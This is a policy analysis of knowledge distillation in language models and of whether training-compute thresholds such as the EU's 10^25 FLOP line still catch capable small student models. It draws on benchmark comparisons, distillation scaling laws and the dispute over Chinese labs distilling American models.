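Comparing a student with its own base model rules out some of these explanations. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored more than 40 points higher on AIME 2024 than its base model. Both had the same pretraining, so better pretraining data or a longer pretraining run can't explain the difference. People who call a student near-frontier are usually comparing it with an older or larger model from another company, and those factors matter much more in that comparison.

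### Better base models and longer training

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only part of the improved training recipe, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

Developers also train small models on far more text than is most compute-efficient. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best predictions for a given amount of compute. Training on far more than that is called overtraining. It makes sense for a company with many users, because a smaller model costs less each time it runs.

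Qwen3-8B trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter, which is 225 times the rule of thumb. The same compute would have trained a model 15 times its size on 2.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (120 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

If Qwen3-8B performs like an older 100-billion-parameter model, one reason may be that it took just as much compute to train. A training-compute threshold accounts for overtraining well, because every extra token adds to the student's own compute total.

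### General algorithmic progress

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, whether or not a model is distilled from a teacher. *The role of compute thresholds* cites research estimating that this progress doubles effective compute about every nine months, or multiplies it by 2.5 a year.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick about nine months after Llama 3.1 405B. At the average rate of progress, Maverick should have needed half as much compute to match the older model, but it scored higher with a seventeenth as much. Maverick learned from a giant teacher model, Behemoth, but most of the saving was possible without one. An updated DeepSeek-V3, which had no deliberate teacher in pretraining, came close to Maverick with about 1.5 times Maverick's compute.

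The nine-month figure is an average, and it may fit small students poorly. Epoch AI points out that some innovations, such as the Transformer architecture, save more compute at larger scales, so a small model may benefit less from them. It also thinks reasoning training improved efficiency much more than most other innovations. Much of that improvement reached small models through distillation, so it is hard to say whether to credit reasoning training itself or the teacher model.

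### Longer answers

A reasoning student also uses more compute each time it answers. Writing takes about 2N FLOP per token, so a student with 32 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens uses:

2 × (32 × 10^9) × 10,000 = 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B has nearly 13 times as many parameters, but a 700-token answer from it takes slightly less compute:

2 × (405 × 10^9) × 700 ≈ 5.7 × 10^14 FLOP

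A 700-token answer from DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, takes 5.2 × 10^13 FLOP, a twelfth of what the student uses. These figures slightly understate the gap, because the 2N formula leaves out the compute spent attending to earlier text, which grows with the length of the answer.

Compute spent on answers can partly replace compute spent on training, but a training threshold doesn't include it. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored higher on AIME 2024 when DeepSeek took the most common of its 64 answers than R1 did in single attempts. If both models' answers were equally long, the student used about 12 times as much compute per problem as R1. Generating about three or four million long answers with the 32-billion-parameter student takes as much compute as its whole distillation run, though matching its pretraining compute would take more than five billion.

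Extra tokens help only if the model can use them to work through a problem at length and correct its mistakes along the way. Sampling 64 answers from GPT-4o used about 45,000 tokens per problem, several times as many as a reasoning model typically writes, but raised its AIME score by only four points. DeepSeek's students learned to reason at length from R1's traces, so their longer answers are partly a result of distillation and not a separate cause of their success. R1-Zero had learned the same skill by trial and error.

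### Reasoning traces against a larger model

Training on long traces takes more compute than training on short answers, and a developer could use the extra compute to train a larger student instead. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Scale or Reason?*. Their teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered the same prompts with its reasoning switched off and on. They trained one set of Qwen2.5 students on the short answers and another on the full traces. The main dataset had 1.3 million general-purpose examples. Three other models judged the students' answers on 18 benchmarks.

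The table gives average scores on mathematics problems that require a written answer and on general multiple-choice questions.

| Student's parameters | Maths, short answers | Maths, traces | Multiple choice, short answers | Multiple choice, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
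| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

Students trained on traces usually scored higher than students of the same size trained on short answers. In mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces even beat a 14-billion-parameter student trained on short answers. The smallest students sometimes did worse with traces, especially when the training data covered only mathematics. With mathematics-only data, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 8.2% on general written questions after training on traces and 31.8% after training on short answers.

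At equal training compute, larger short-answer students generally did better than smaller reasoning students. On multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter short-answer student reached about the same accuracy as a 3-billion reasoning student with a fifth of the training compute. In mathematics, it roughly matched a 1.5-billion reasoning student that used 1.6 times as much. The reasoning students' answers were 7 to 15 times as long. Much of that length was wasted in the small reasoning students, whose wrong answers were up to twice as long as their correct ones.

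Reasoning students became competitive on written-answer tasks at 7 billion parameters and above, but Boizard and colleagues are inconsistent about how competitive. They say in one passage that no reasoning student matched a short-answer student trained with the same compute, and in another that reasoning students reliably reach the best trade-off at this size. They also found that using reasoning traces for only a quarter to a half of the examples could give most of the benefit.

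These savings apply only to the fine-tuning run. All Qwen2.5 base models were pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, so pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model took 2.3 times as much compute as a 3-billion one and 4.7 times as much as a 1.5-billion one. The smaller reasoning students were more efficient when measured by student-only compute. The extra pretraining matters to a regulator that counts it, but a company that downloads its base model for free can ignore it.

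The experiment shows how much a student can gain from the form of its teacher's answers. At 14 billion parameters, switching on the teacher's reasoning raised the student's mathematics score by 21 points, with the same teacher and prompts. Because both sets of students learned from that teacher, the experiment does not show how much they gained from having a teacher at all.

### The distillation scaling law

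Busbridge and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, compared training with a teacher to training without one. They trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, as Gemma's students did, and not from written reasoning. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%:

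L_S = L_T + G × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. Loss is the average of −log p over new text, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. N_S is the student's number of parameters, D_S is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus an imitation gap, which shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. An infinitely large student with infinite data would match its teacher's loss exactly.

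The teacher's size and training data don't appear in the formula because they affect the student only through the teacher's loss, L_T. Two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students, even if one is much larger.

The factor G makes the imitation gap depend on how good the teacher is:

G = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

Here L₀ is the loss the student would reach by training on the same amount of text without a teacher, and c₀, c₁, d₁ and f₁ are additional fitted constants. G rises as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. The rate of increase depends on whether the teacher or the student is the stronger learner, based on a comparison of L_T with L₀. The constant d₁ sets the point where the rate changes between these two cases.

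A better teacher therefore has a lower loss but leaves a larger imitation gap, and the student's loss is the sum of the two. In an invented example, a teacher with a loss of 2.5 leaves a gap of 0.20, so the student's loss is 2.70. A teacher at 2.3 with a gap of 0.30 gives a better student, at 2.60. But if a teacher at 2.1 leaves a gap of 0.55, the student's loss goes back up to 2.65. This effect, where a stronger teacher produces a worse student, is called the capacity gap.

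Busbridge and colleagues found that the capacity gap depends on how well each model can learn, which includes how long the student trains. Earlier researchers often described the gap as a difference in size. The finding would explain why Google DeepMind got better students from small teachers in short runs and from large teachers in long ones. It also means that a more powerful teacher does not automatically improve every student.

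### When a teacher saves compute

Whether distillation is efficient depends on who pays for the teacher. The full compute bill has three parts:

C ≈ 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T

The first part is training the student, the second is running the teacher over the student's text, and the third is training the teacher, which has N_T parameters and trains on D_T tokens. (Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact count than 2N per token, since the approximation is poor for small models reading long texts.)

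If the teacher already exists, the developer can leave out the third part. Distillation then gives a better student than ordinary pretraining, but only up to an amount of compute or data that rises with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary pretraining catches up and can do better, because a distilled student is still limited by its teacher.

If the developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary pretraining always works better than distillation. Busbridge and colleagues point out that it would be strange if training a teacher first could beat training directly on the text with the same total compute. Distillation can become worthwhile if the developer will use the teacher for many students or also plans to sell access to it.

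Training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model took 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the 27-billion-parameter model was its teacher, running the teacher took another 4.4 × 10^23 and training it took 2.1 × 10^24. The total is about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the 9-billion-parameter model directly on 54 trillion tokens instead of 8 trillion. By the scaling law, that would have produced a model at least as good, if Google could have found that much good text. But Google wanted the 27-billion-parameter model anyway, so distilling from it added only the compute needed to run it.

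The largest developers of student models all use each teacher for several purposes. Alibaba used its large Qwen3 models as products and as teachers for six smaller ones. DeepSeek's teacher took about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or 6 × 10^23 for each of its first six students, even if none of that compute is assigned to the teacher's own users. Distilling another student takes little additional compute because the teacher has already been trained. This does not show that the first model with a given ability could have been built with as little compute as its students.

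The law is limited evidence about reasoning models because it covers predictions of ordinary web text and comes from experiments much smaller than commercial training runs. Reasoning traces also contain text that may be rare on the web, so training on more web pages might not replace them. In DeepSeek's own comparison, distillation from R1 clearly beat reinforcement learning on the same base model, though newer methods have narrowed that gap.

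### A model as its own teacher

A company can sometimes get the benefit of a teacher without using a stronger model. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, published in July by the AI company CTGT, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on financial reasoning in two ways. One version learned from answers by DeepSeek V4 Flash, which CTGT describes as a more advanced model. The other received hints about its own mistakes, continued its answers with corrections, and then trained on those continuations. The two versions performed equally well in every repetition of the experiment.

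With answers limited to 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled model scored 83.6% on FinanceReasoning, a test of financial problems. Kimi K3, a much larger Chinese model, scored 81.9% and cost 160 times as much per query. The limit may have lowered the scores of models that normally write longer answers.

CTGT sells AI to financial companies and was promoting its own model, so these results need independent confirmation. Hints about mistakes also bring in outside information, because something has to identify the mistakes. The results concern only one field and a base model that could already reason well. They suggest that such a model may need good corrections more than it needs a stronger teacher, but they offer little guidance on a 3-billion-parameter base model that rarely produces a correct answer to improve on.

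The study was mainly about political censorship, which the student did not detectably pick up from its teacher. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher for censorship on politically sensitive questions about China than on matched questions about other countries. The student, trained on the teacher's financial answers, showed no significant change from the original gpt-oss-120b.

### The dispute over Chinese models

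Early in 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accusation started a dispute over how much large Chinese models have gained from distilling American ones. The Chinese models are much bigger than the student models discussed so far, but most of the recent estimates of the gain from distillation come from this dispute.

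CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that distillation has a large effect. Its argument relies mainly on the scale of the data collection and on the companies' behavior. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. CNAS argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into something that didn't work. The report also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said Chinese companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and notes that few companies in China sell expert-written training data.

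The companies collected a lot of data, but in very unequal amounts. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that a third of this would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude", but by its own figures it would be 8 to 21 times as large. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only 150,000. At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek collected at most 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than it used to train its own student models.

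Lambert thinks MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough data to improve their post-training meaningfully. Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset had 20 billion tokens, and he considers a tenfold increase reasonable. But he doubts that distillation was crucial to the companies' success, partly because a given teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse. In Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap*, a podcast from July, he puts the likely gain at "a few months on a specific domain". He adds that researchers have repeatedly tried and failed to improve open datasets by switching to the strongest available teacher. Some still use traces from QwQ-32B, which he calls ancient.

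The other sceptical argument is that the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as a "cold start" that gives a model enough skill to begin learning from its own attempts. Without a teacher, a company could have the model answer each problem many times and train it on the correct answers. This works but takes more compute. Chinese companies could also hire experts to write examples, as American companies do. A teacher's traces don't solve the harder problems of building varied practice tasks and grading the results reliably.

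CNAS partly answers this by listing grading as one use of American models. A strong model can judge work that a simple program can't check, such as a large codebase converted to another language. Lambert considers such grading impractical for a whole training run, which might involve 20 to 40 million attempts. Even at one request per attempt, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to all three companies would not be enough. A company could still use a stronger model to grade a small, difficult part of the work.

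DeepSeek-R1 supports the sceptics on reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much, yet the two scored about the same on AIME. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its hidden reasoning traces, but R1-Zero, which had no example traces to start from, came within two points of R1 on the same test. R1-Zero's base model was trained on some OpenAI answers from the web, so a teacher model still had some influence on it.

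Epoch AI has the most specific estimate of the overall benefit, a weak guess that distillation lets a company approach broad frontier capabilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. The savings can be much greater for a narrow set of skills. Epoch AI bases this guess on Olmo 3, DeepSeek's student models and OpenAI's small models. It does not treat the guess as precise because the savings in these cases are measured in different units.

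This is hard to compare with Lambert's figure of a few months. A threefold saving equals about 14 months of algorithmic progress if algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months. But companies also advance the frontier by using more compute, so the same saving would close fewer months of the actual gap. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. Nobody knows how long it would have been without distillation.

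The lag might also have stayed short for other reasons. Epoch AI thinks the gap in total compute between the two countries' companies probably hasn't changed much, which could explain a steady lag on its own. Lambert is coming to think that Chinese companies get more from each dollar, and he believes they gained access to many more chips in late 2025 and early 2026. They also have fewer users to serve, which leaves more of those chips for training.

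Indirect tests have not settled the question. A company that learns from the frontier should need fewer experiments of its own, so a larger share of its research compute should go to final training runs. Epoch AI found that MiniMax's spending fits this pattern, but spending by Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, does not. CNAS notes that Chinese models score better in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. This could be because they copied the skills that are easiest to extract, or because their developers concentrated on commercially useful skills.

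A White House memorandum in April said that models made by unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that this is no longer always true, citing GLM 5.1's cybersecurity abilities. If a suspected student outperforms its suspected teacher, the student's developer must have added something, but this doesn't show how much of the student's performance came from distillation.

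The disagreement was still open late in the year. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, discussed whether distillation explains the US-China gap. Lambert stressed at the start how uncertain both of them were about where AI is heading. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, called distillation's influence on Chinese capabilities "plausibly significant". They separate capabilities that China developed itself from those it derived from the United States, to understand what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. Progress that depends on distilling American models would presumably slow too, while China's independent progress could continue.

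Measuring the gain directly would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS concedes that outsiders have neither the base models nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The evidence is better for small models because researchers can afford to make such comparisons. That evidence also suggests that small models depend more on a teacher than large ones do, since reinforcement learning alone gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B a much lower AIME score than it gave the far larger DeepSeek-V3-Base.

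## Whether a student's own compute can still signal its capability

Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a student's ability came from its teacher. A regulator who uses training compute as a filter has a narrower question: if a model took little compute to train, is it safe to assume that the model is not very capable? The argument against that assumption has three premises and a conclusion:

- The student's own training compute is below the threshold.
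- The student is about as capable as models above the threshold.
- Distillation lets developers make such students again and again.
- Therefore, a student's own compute misses models that the threshold was meant to catch.

### How well the cases support the argument

Training a capable student model can clearly take less than 10^25 FLOP, if only the compute used to train the student counts. Llama 4 Maverick took about 22% of that amount, phi-4 about 9% and VibeThinker-3B about 3%. All three would still be below 10^25 FLOP if these estimates were too low by a factor of four.

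There is less evidence that students are as capable as models above the compute threshold. DeepSeek's students and VibeThinker-3B match larger models mainly in mathematics and programming. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on two of 13 tests, and Maverick's lead over Llama 3.1 405B depends on Meta's disputed results. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that matching a teacher's test score is not enough to show that a student has retained the teacher's capability. It describes distillation as a "lossy projection" and proposes that developers publish a statement of what their students have lost. Such losses matter to regulators because a student that has lost its teacher's factual knowledge may be less dangerous than its mathematics scores suggest, while one that has lost its teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests may be more dangerous.

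There is strong evidence that developers can repeat distillation. DeepSeek made six students from one dataset, Alibaba made six with two teachers, and Google has distilled several generations of small models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says that distillation "decouples deployment capabilities from the original training run". But developers can also get high scores from little compute in other ways. DeepSeek-V3 came close to Maverick without a deliberate teacher in pretraining, so even a perfect rule for distillation would leave some capable models below the compute threshold.

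The conclusion also depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to catch every model above some fixed level of danger, it fails when a student trained below it reaches that level, even if larger models got there a year earlier. *The Closing Window* (2026) takes this view, arguing that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models trained below the threshold remain harmless.

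The other possible purpose of a compute threshold is to catch whichever models are most capable at the time. The EU's *AI Act* defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), read this as a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve. On their reading, a threshold does not fail if it leaves out a student that only matches last year's best models.

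### Counting the misses

A good proxy gives few misses and few false alarms, and it keeps working as training methods change. The table applies all three ways of counting compute to the main cases. It uses GPQA Diamond because nearly all the students have a score on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash is missing because Google has not published compute figures for the model or its teacher.

| Student | Distillation-run FLOP | Student-only FLOP | Teacher-inclusive FLOP | Above 10^25 with the teacher? | GPQA Diamond |
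|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | not published | at least 3.2 × 10^23 | unknown | unknown | 70.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^25 | yes | 69.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3.6–5.4 × 10^21 | 6.6 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 | too close to call | 65.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.7–2.5 × 10^21 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^24 | no | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | about 2 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6.5 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 | only with both teachers | 62.0 |
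| Phi-4 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^25 | probably | 56.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 | unknown | unknown | 42.4 |
| Minitron 8B | 4.7 × 10^21 | 7.5 × 10^23 | 7.6 × 10^23 | no | – |

For models that learned from a teacher throughout pretraining, the distillation run is the entire pretraining run. The figure for Qwen3-8B covers only its on-policy stage.

Llama 3.1 405B is a useful comparison because it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the 10^25 threshold, and scored 49.0% on GPQA. Six of the eight students beat that score, though phi-4 did so by only about 14 questions. Minitron 8B has no GPQA score here, but it was more than 20 points behind Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU. All six students that beat Llama fall below the threshold whether we count distillation-run compute or student-only compute, so the threshold misses all six under either count. Adding the teacher's compute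 puts Maverick, and probably phi-4, above the threshold. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is still clearly below it, and the other three are uncertain.

The misses disappear if the bar is raised to the score of OpenAI's o1, which was 75.7% in December 2024. Epoch AI's rough guess is that o1's compute was about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. None of the students in the table reached 75.7%, not even VibeThinker-3B, which came out 18 months later. Google's Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model scored 82.3%, and its training compute is almost certainly below the threshold, but Google hasn't confirmed that it had a teacher. By 2026 the frontier was also higher still.

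The threshold also produces false alarms. Llama 3.1 405B will always be above 10^25 FLOP, although a model with 3 billion parameters now scores 21 points higher on this test. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, so such cases will become more common if their forecast is right. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that false alarms do little harm when a threshold only requires developers to register a model, because the worst result is unnecessary paperwork. That defence is weaker for the European threshold, which also requires developers to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and secure it.

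The proxy's weakest point is its stability over time. VibeThinker-3B came out 23 months after Llama 3.1 405B and beat its GPQA score with roughly a hundredth of the compute. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given capability every nine months, it should have needed about a sixth as much. This is only one test, and Llama 3.1 405B did not write out long reasoning before answering. Still, a regulator who had lowered the compute threshold at the average rate of progress would have missed VibeThinker-3B by a wide margin.

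### Why adding the teacher is not enough

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student stays below the 10^25 FLOP threshold even when its teacher's compute is included, because the teacher, R1, took less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 is itself below the threshold, and no rule for attributing a teacher's compute to its student can change that.

Counting a very large teacher's compute creates the reverse problem, because the total can overstate the student's capability. Any student of Behemoth would have a teacher-inclusive total of at least 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, even if it had only a few million parameters and could barely write a sentence. The total would be almost the same whether the student trained on ten of Behemoth's answers or ten billion. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, was trained on commercial models' reasoning traces but solved only about half of a set of school word problems. If its teacher took more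 than 10^25 FLOP to train, counting that compute would put the student in the same class as the most advanced models.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe distillation as one of several ways to get a highly capable model without crossing a compute threshold. They propose that regulators either cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold or use a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

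Of the six misses, a rule covering students of large teachers would catch Maverick and probably phi-4. The lower threshold would catch Maverick, Qwen3-8B and both of DeepSeek's students. It would catch phi-4 only if regulators also counted the compute that generated its training data, which raises phi-4's total from 8.6 × 10^23 to about 1.1 × 10^24. If regulators adopted both remedies, only VibeThinker-3B might still be missed, depending on how large its unnamed teachers were. The lower threshold would also cover Gemma 3 27B, which did not beat the bar.

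The factor of ten is a rough guess. Pistillo and Villalobos infer it partly from students with about a tenth of their teachers' parameters, but a smaller model doesn't necessarily take proportionally less compute. The savings they cite also vary widely. In one set of experiments, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 2.5 times less compute, while another student took 50 times less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos considered the lower threshold practical because fewer than 40 organizations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024.

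### The wider criticism of compute

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between compute and risk changes too fast for any fixed threshold. She listed distillation among the techniques that improve a model but that compute thresholds don't account for. On a public leaderboard, the best score for models with up to 13 billion parameters had risen from about 39% to 77% in two years. One model with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute as a measure of capability than against size, since a small model may have been trained on far more text than a large one.

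Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year. This would limit the growth in false alarms, but it could worsen the problem of missed students, because the threshold would rise with the largest training runs while students stayed small. She also proposes an index that combines several measures, which would be better at identifying capable students if it included test scores.

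Another problem is that a plain sum of training operations gives them all the same weight, though some improve a model far more than others. In its joint article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o. Reasoning training probably added less than 10% to the compute, yet the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI thinks spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. Distillation from R1 greatly raised the Qwen base models' scores with an even smaller share of extra compute.

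Epoch AI doubts that periodic updates to the threshold will solve this, since the training process keeps changing. It would still use compute as one input, because it expects that the most capable models will still be trained with the most compute.

The rules also do not count the compute that a model uses to answer (inference compute), which can partly replace training compute. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime imposes duties based on inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that counting it would be difficult because the total would depend on how each customer used the model.

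Thresholds also give developers a reason to move compute where the rules don't count it. To make this harder, Casper and colleagues want laws to set separate limits on compute and cost. Using machine-written text instead of human-written text saves money but takes a lot of compute, so a developer would find it difficult to keep both figures low. A student's developer might do so easily, since post-training a small model can be very cheap and the proposal exempts openly available base models and teachers.

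Regulators who try to adjust the threshold face a dilemma. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that the threshold has to rise to spare startups, because compute keeps getting cheaper. But developers also learn to do more with the same compute, and a higher threshold exempts more of the capable small models that result. In the essay's example, 8-billion-parameter models matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better algorithms are a reason both to lower the threshold, since the same ability takes less compute, and to raise it, since more small organizations can build capable models.

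### Harm with consumer hardware

Failing to flag small models matters to a regulator only if they can do serious harm. In *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the research organization RAND, Puri (2026) argues that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can. Models of this size increasingly run on consumer hardware.

Puri first measured how quickly models have shrunk, using a leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with results for more than 5,000 open models on six tests, including MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. For each date, Puri took the models whose average score exceeded a given level and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. The size needed for an average of 35% dropped about tenfold in a year, and the trend was similar on each test alone.

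Like Hooker's comparisons, this result is about parameters, not training compute. The study also doesn't separate distillation from other causes, and Puri accepts that some developers tune their models to do well on such tests. The result is good evidence that people need less hardware to run a model with a given score, but weak evidence about whether that model is above or below a training threshold.

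Puri then estimated the computing power that four kinds of attack would need, each based on real events:

- Fraudulent emails to about 1,000 employees, modeled on a 2015 fraud that cost the network equipment company Ubiquiti more than $46 million.
- About 65,000 divisive posts in two weeks, modeled on a network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit.
- About 100,000 fake nude images for blackmail in roughly a month, modeled on the use of an app called DeepNude.
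- A phone call in a cloned voice, with each reply ready within seconds.

To get the estimates, Puri ran text, image and speech models on an NVIDIA V100, an older data-center chip, and measured the work each piece of output required. The simulations varied the number and length of the outputs, the size of the model and the time available. Puri then widened each range by a factor of ten at both ends. A single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle a large part of the range for every attack. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover even the highest estimates.

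A short calculation shows why so little hardware is enough. In Puri's largest version of the posting campaign, a 30-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each:

2 × (30 × 10^9) × (100,000 × 100) = 6 × 10^17 FLOP

DeepSeek used thousands of times as much just to fine-tune its 32-billion-parameter student.

The simulations show that attackers could get the compute they need, but they don't show that the attacks would succeed. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that small models are good enough for these attacks, but cites some supporting evidence. In one study, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

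Compute thresholds also mainly target harms other than these attacks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that thresholds are a poor tool against harms such as fake sexual images, but defends them as a way to detect abilities that no model has yet, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. Puri's findings are therefore clearer evidence of a gap in AI policy than of a failure of the thresholds.

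Governments could try to close that gap by restricting access to much smaller amounts of compute. Puri compared the attacks with five ordinary uses of AI and reported that every ordinary use took more compute than any attack. The paper's figures contradict this for the smaller uses. By its estimates, a day of transcription for a 20-seat call center takes 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP, but even the smallest version of the posting campaign, with 50,000 posts of 50 tokens from a 2-billion-parameter model, takes 10^16.

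Puri's main point holds despite the error. A compute limit low enough to block the posting campaign would also block predicting the structures of 559 proteins, which took 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, and training a system to recommend advertisements, which took 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP.

Lowering the training-compute threshold has a similar drawback. To cover VibeThinker-3B, the EU would have to reduce its systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The lower threshold would also cover Minitron 8B, Gemma 3 27B and even Qwen3-1.7B, which scored only 40.1% on GPQA Diamond. Puri instead suggests evaluating models by their capabilities, using AI for defence and making institutions harder to attack, but admits that each of these is difficult.

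### The teacher-first defence

Defenders of thresholds can accept all six misses and argue that the threshold was never meant to catch student models. Heim and Koessler think it is most important to include models beyond the current frontier, because these may have new dangerous abilities. They accept that a threshold set that high may miss some risky models. Transformer recommends testing the largest new models for dangerous abilities and raising the threshold if the tests find none. It leaves open what to do when such abilities later spread to smaller models.

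Defenders of compute thresholds could argue that if a strong student needs a stronger teacher, the teacher will have crossed the threshold first, and evaluators will know what it can do before anyone copies its abilities into a smaller model. *The role of compute thresholds* argues more generally that responsible work at the frontier can give people time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities become widespread.

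The evidence partly supports this argument. Phi-4 trailed its teacher on most tests, and in 2025 the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. That delay is roughly the time available to prepare defences.

However, Heim and Koessler also expected that improvements after pretraining would rarely let a model catch up with one that had far more pretraining compute. This proved too optimistic for reasoning tests, where DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student easily beat GPT-4o, although GPT-4o probably took about ten times as much compute to train. The expectation was more accurate for factual knowledge, where phi-4 was far behind GPT-4o.

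The defence also assumes that the teacher is above the threshold and is examined first. R1 and the large Qwen3 models were not above it. DeepSeek released R1 and its six students at the same time. Meta trained Maverick while its teacher, Behemoth, was still in training, so Maverick was ready before anyone could test the finished teacher. VibeThinker-3B had several teachers and then went through reinforcement learning, so examining each teacher would not necessarily have shown what the student could do.

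### Unreleased, foreign and open teachers

A developer might train a teacher above the threshold, keep it private and sell only a student below it. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "Incognito" model. Whether regulators would notice depends on how well they verify compute reports and whether they check models used only inside a company. Behemoth shows that the arrangement is realistic, though Meta announced it openly and nothing suggests that the company held it back to avoid regulation.

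A foreign teacher may be out of a regulator's reach. The EU's duties apply to companies that offer a model on its market, wherever they are based, so a developer elsewhere could keep its teacher off that market and offer only the student there. European regulators would then know the student's compute, but perhaps nothing about the teacher. In the opposite case, a foreign company collects answers from an American model, as Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing. Tests of the American model could still warn governments about what the students might learn, but the government that ordered those tests might have no authority over the students' developers.

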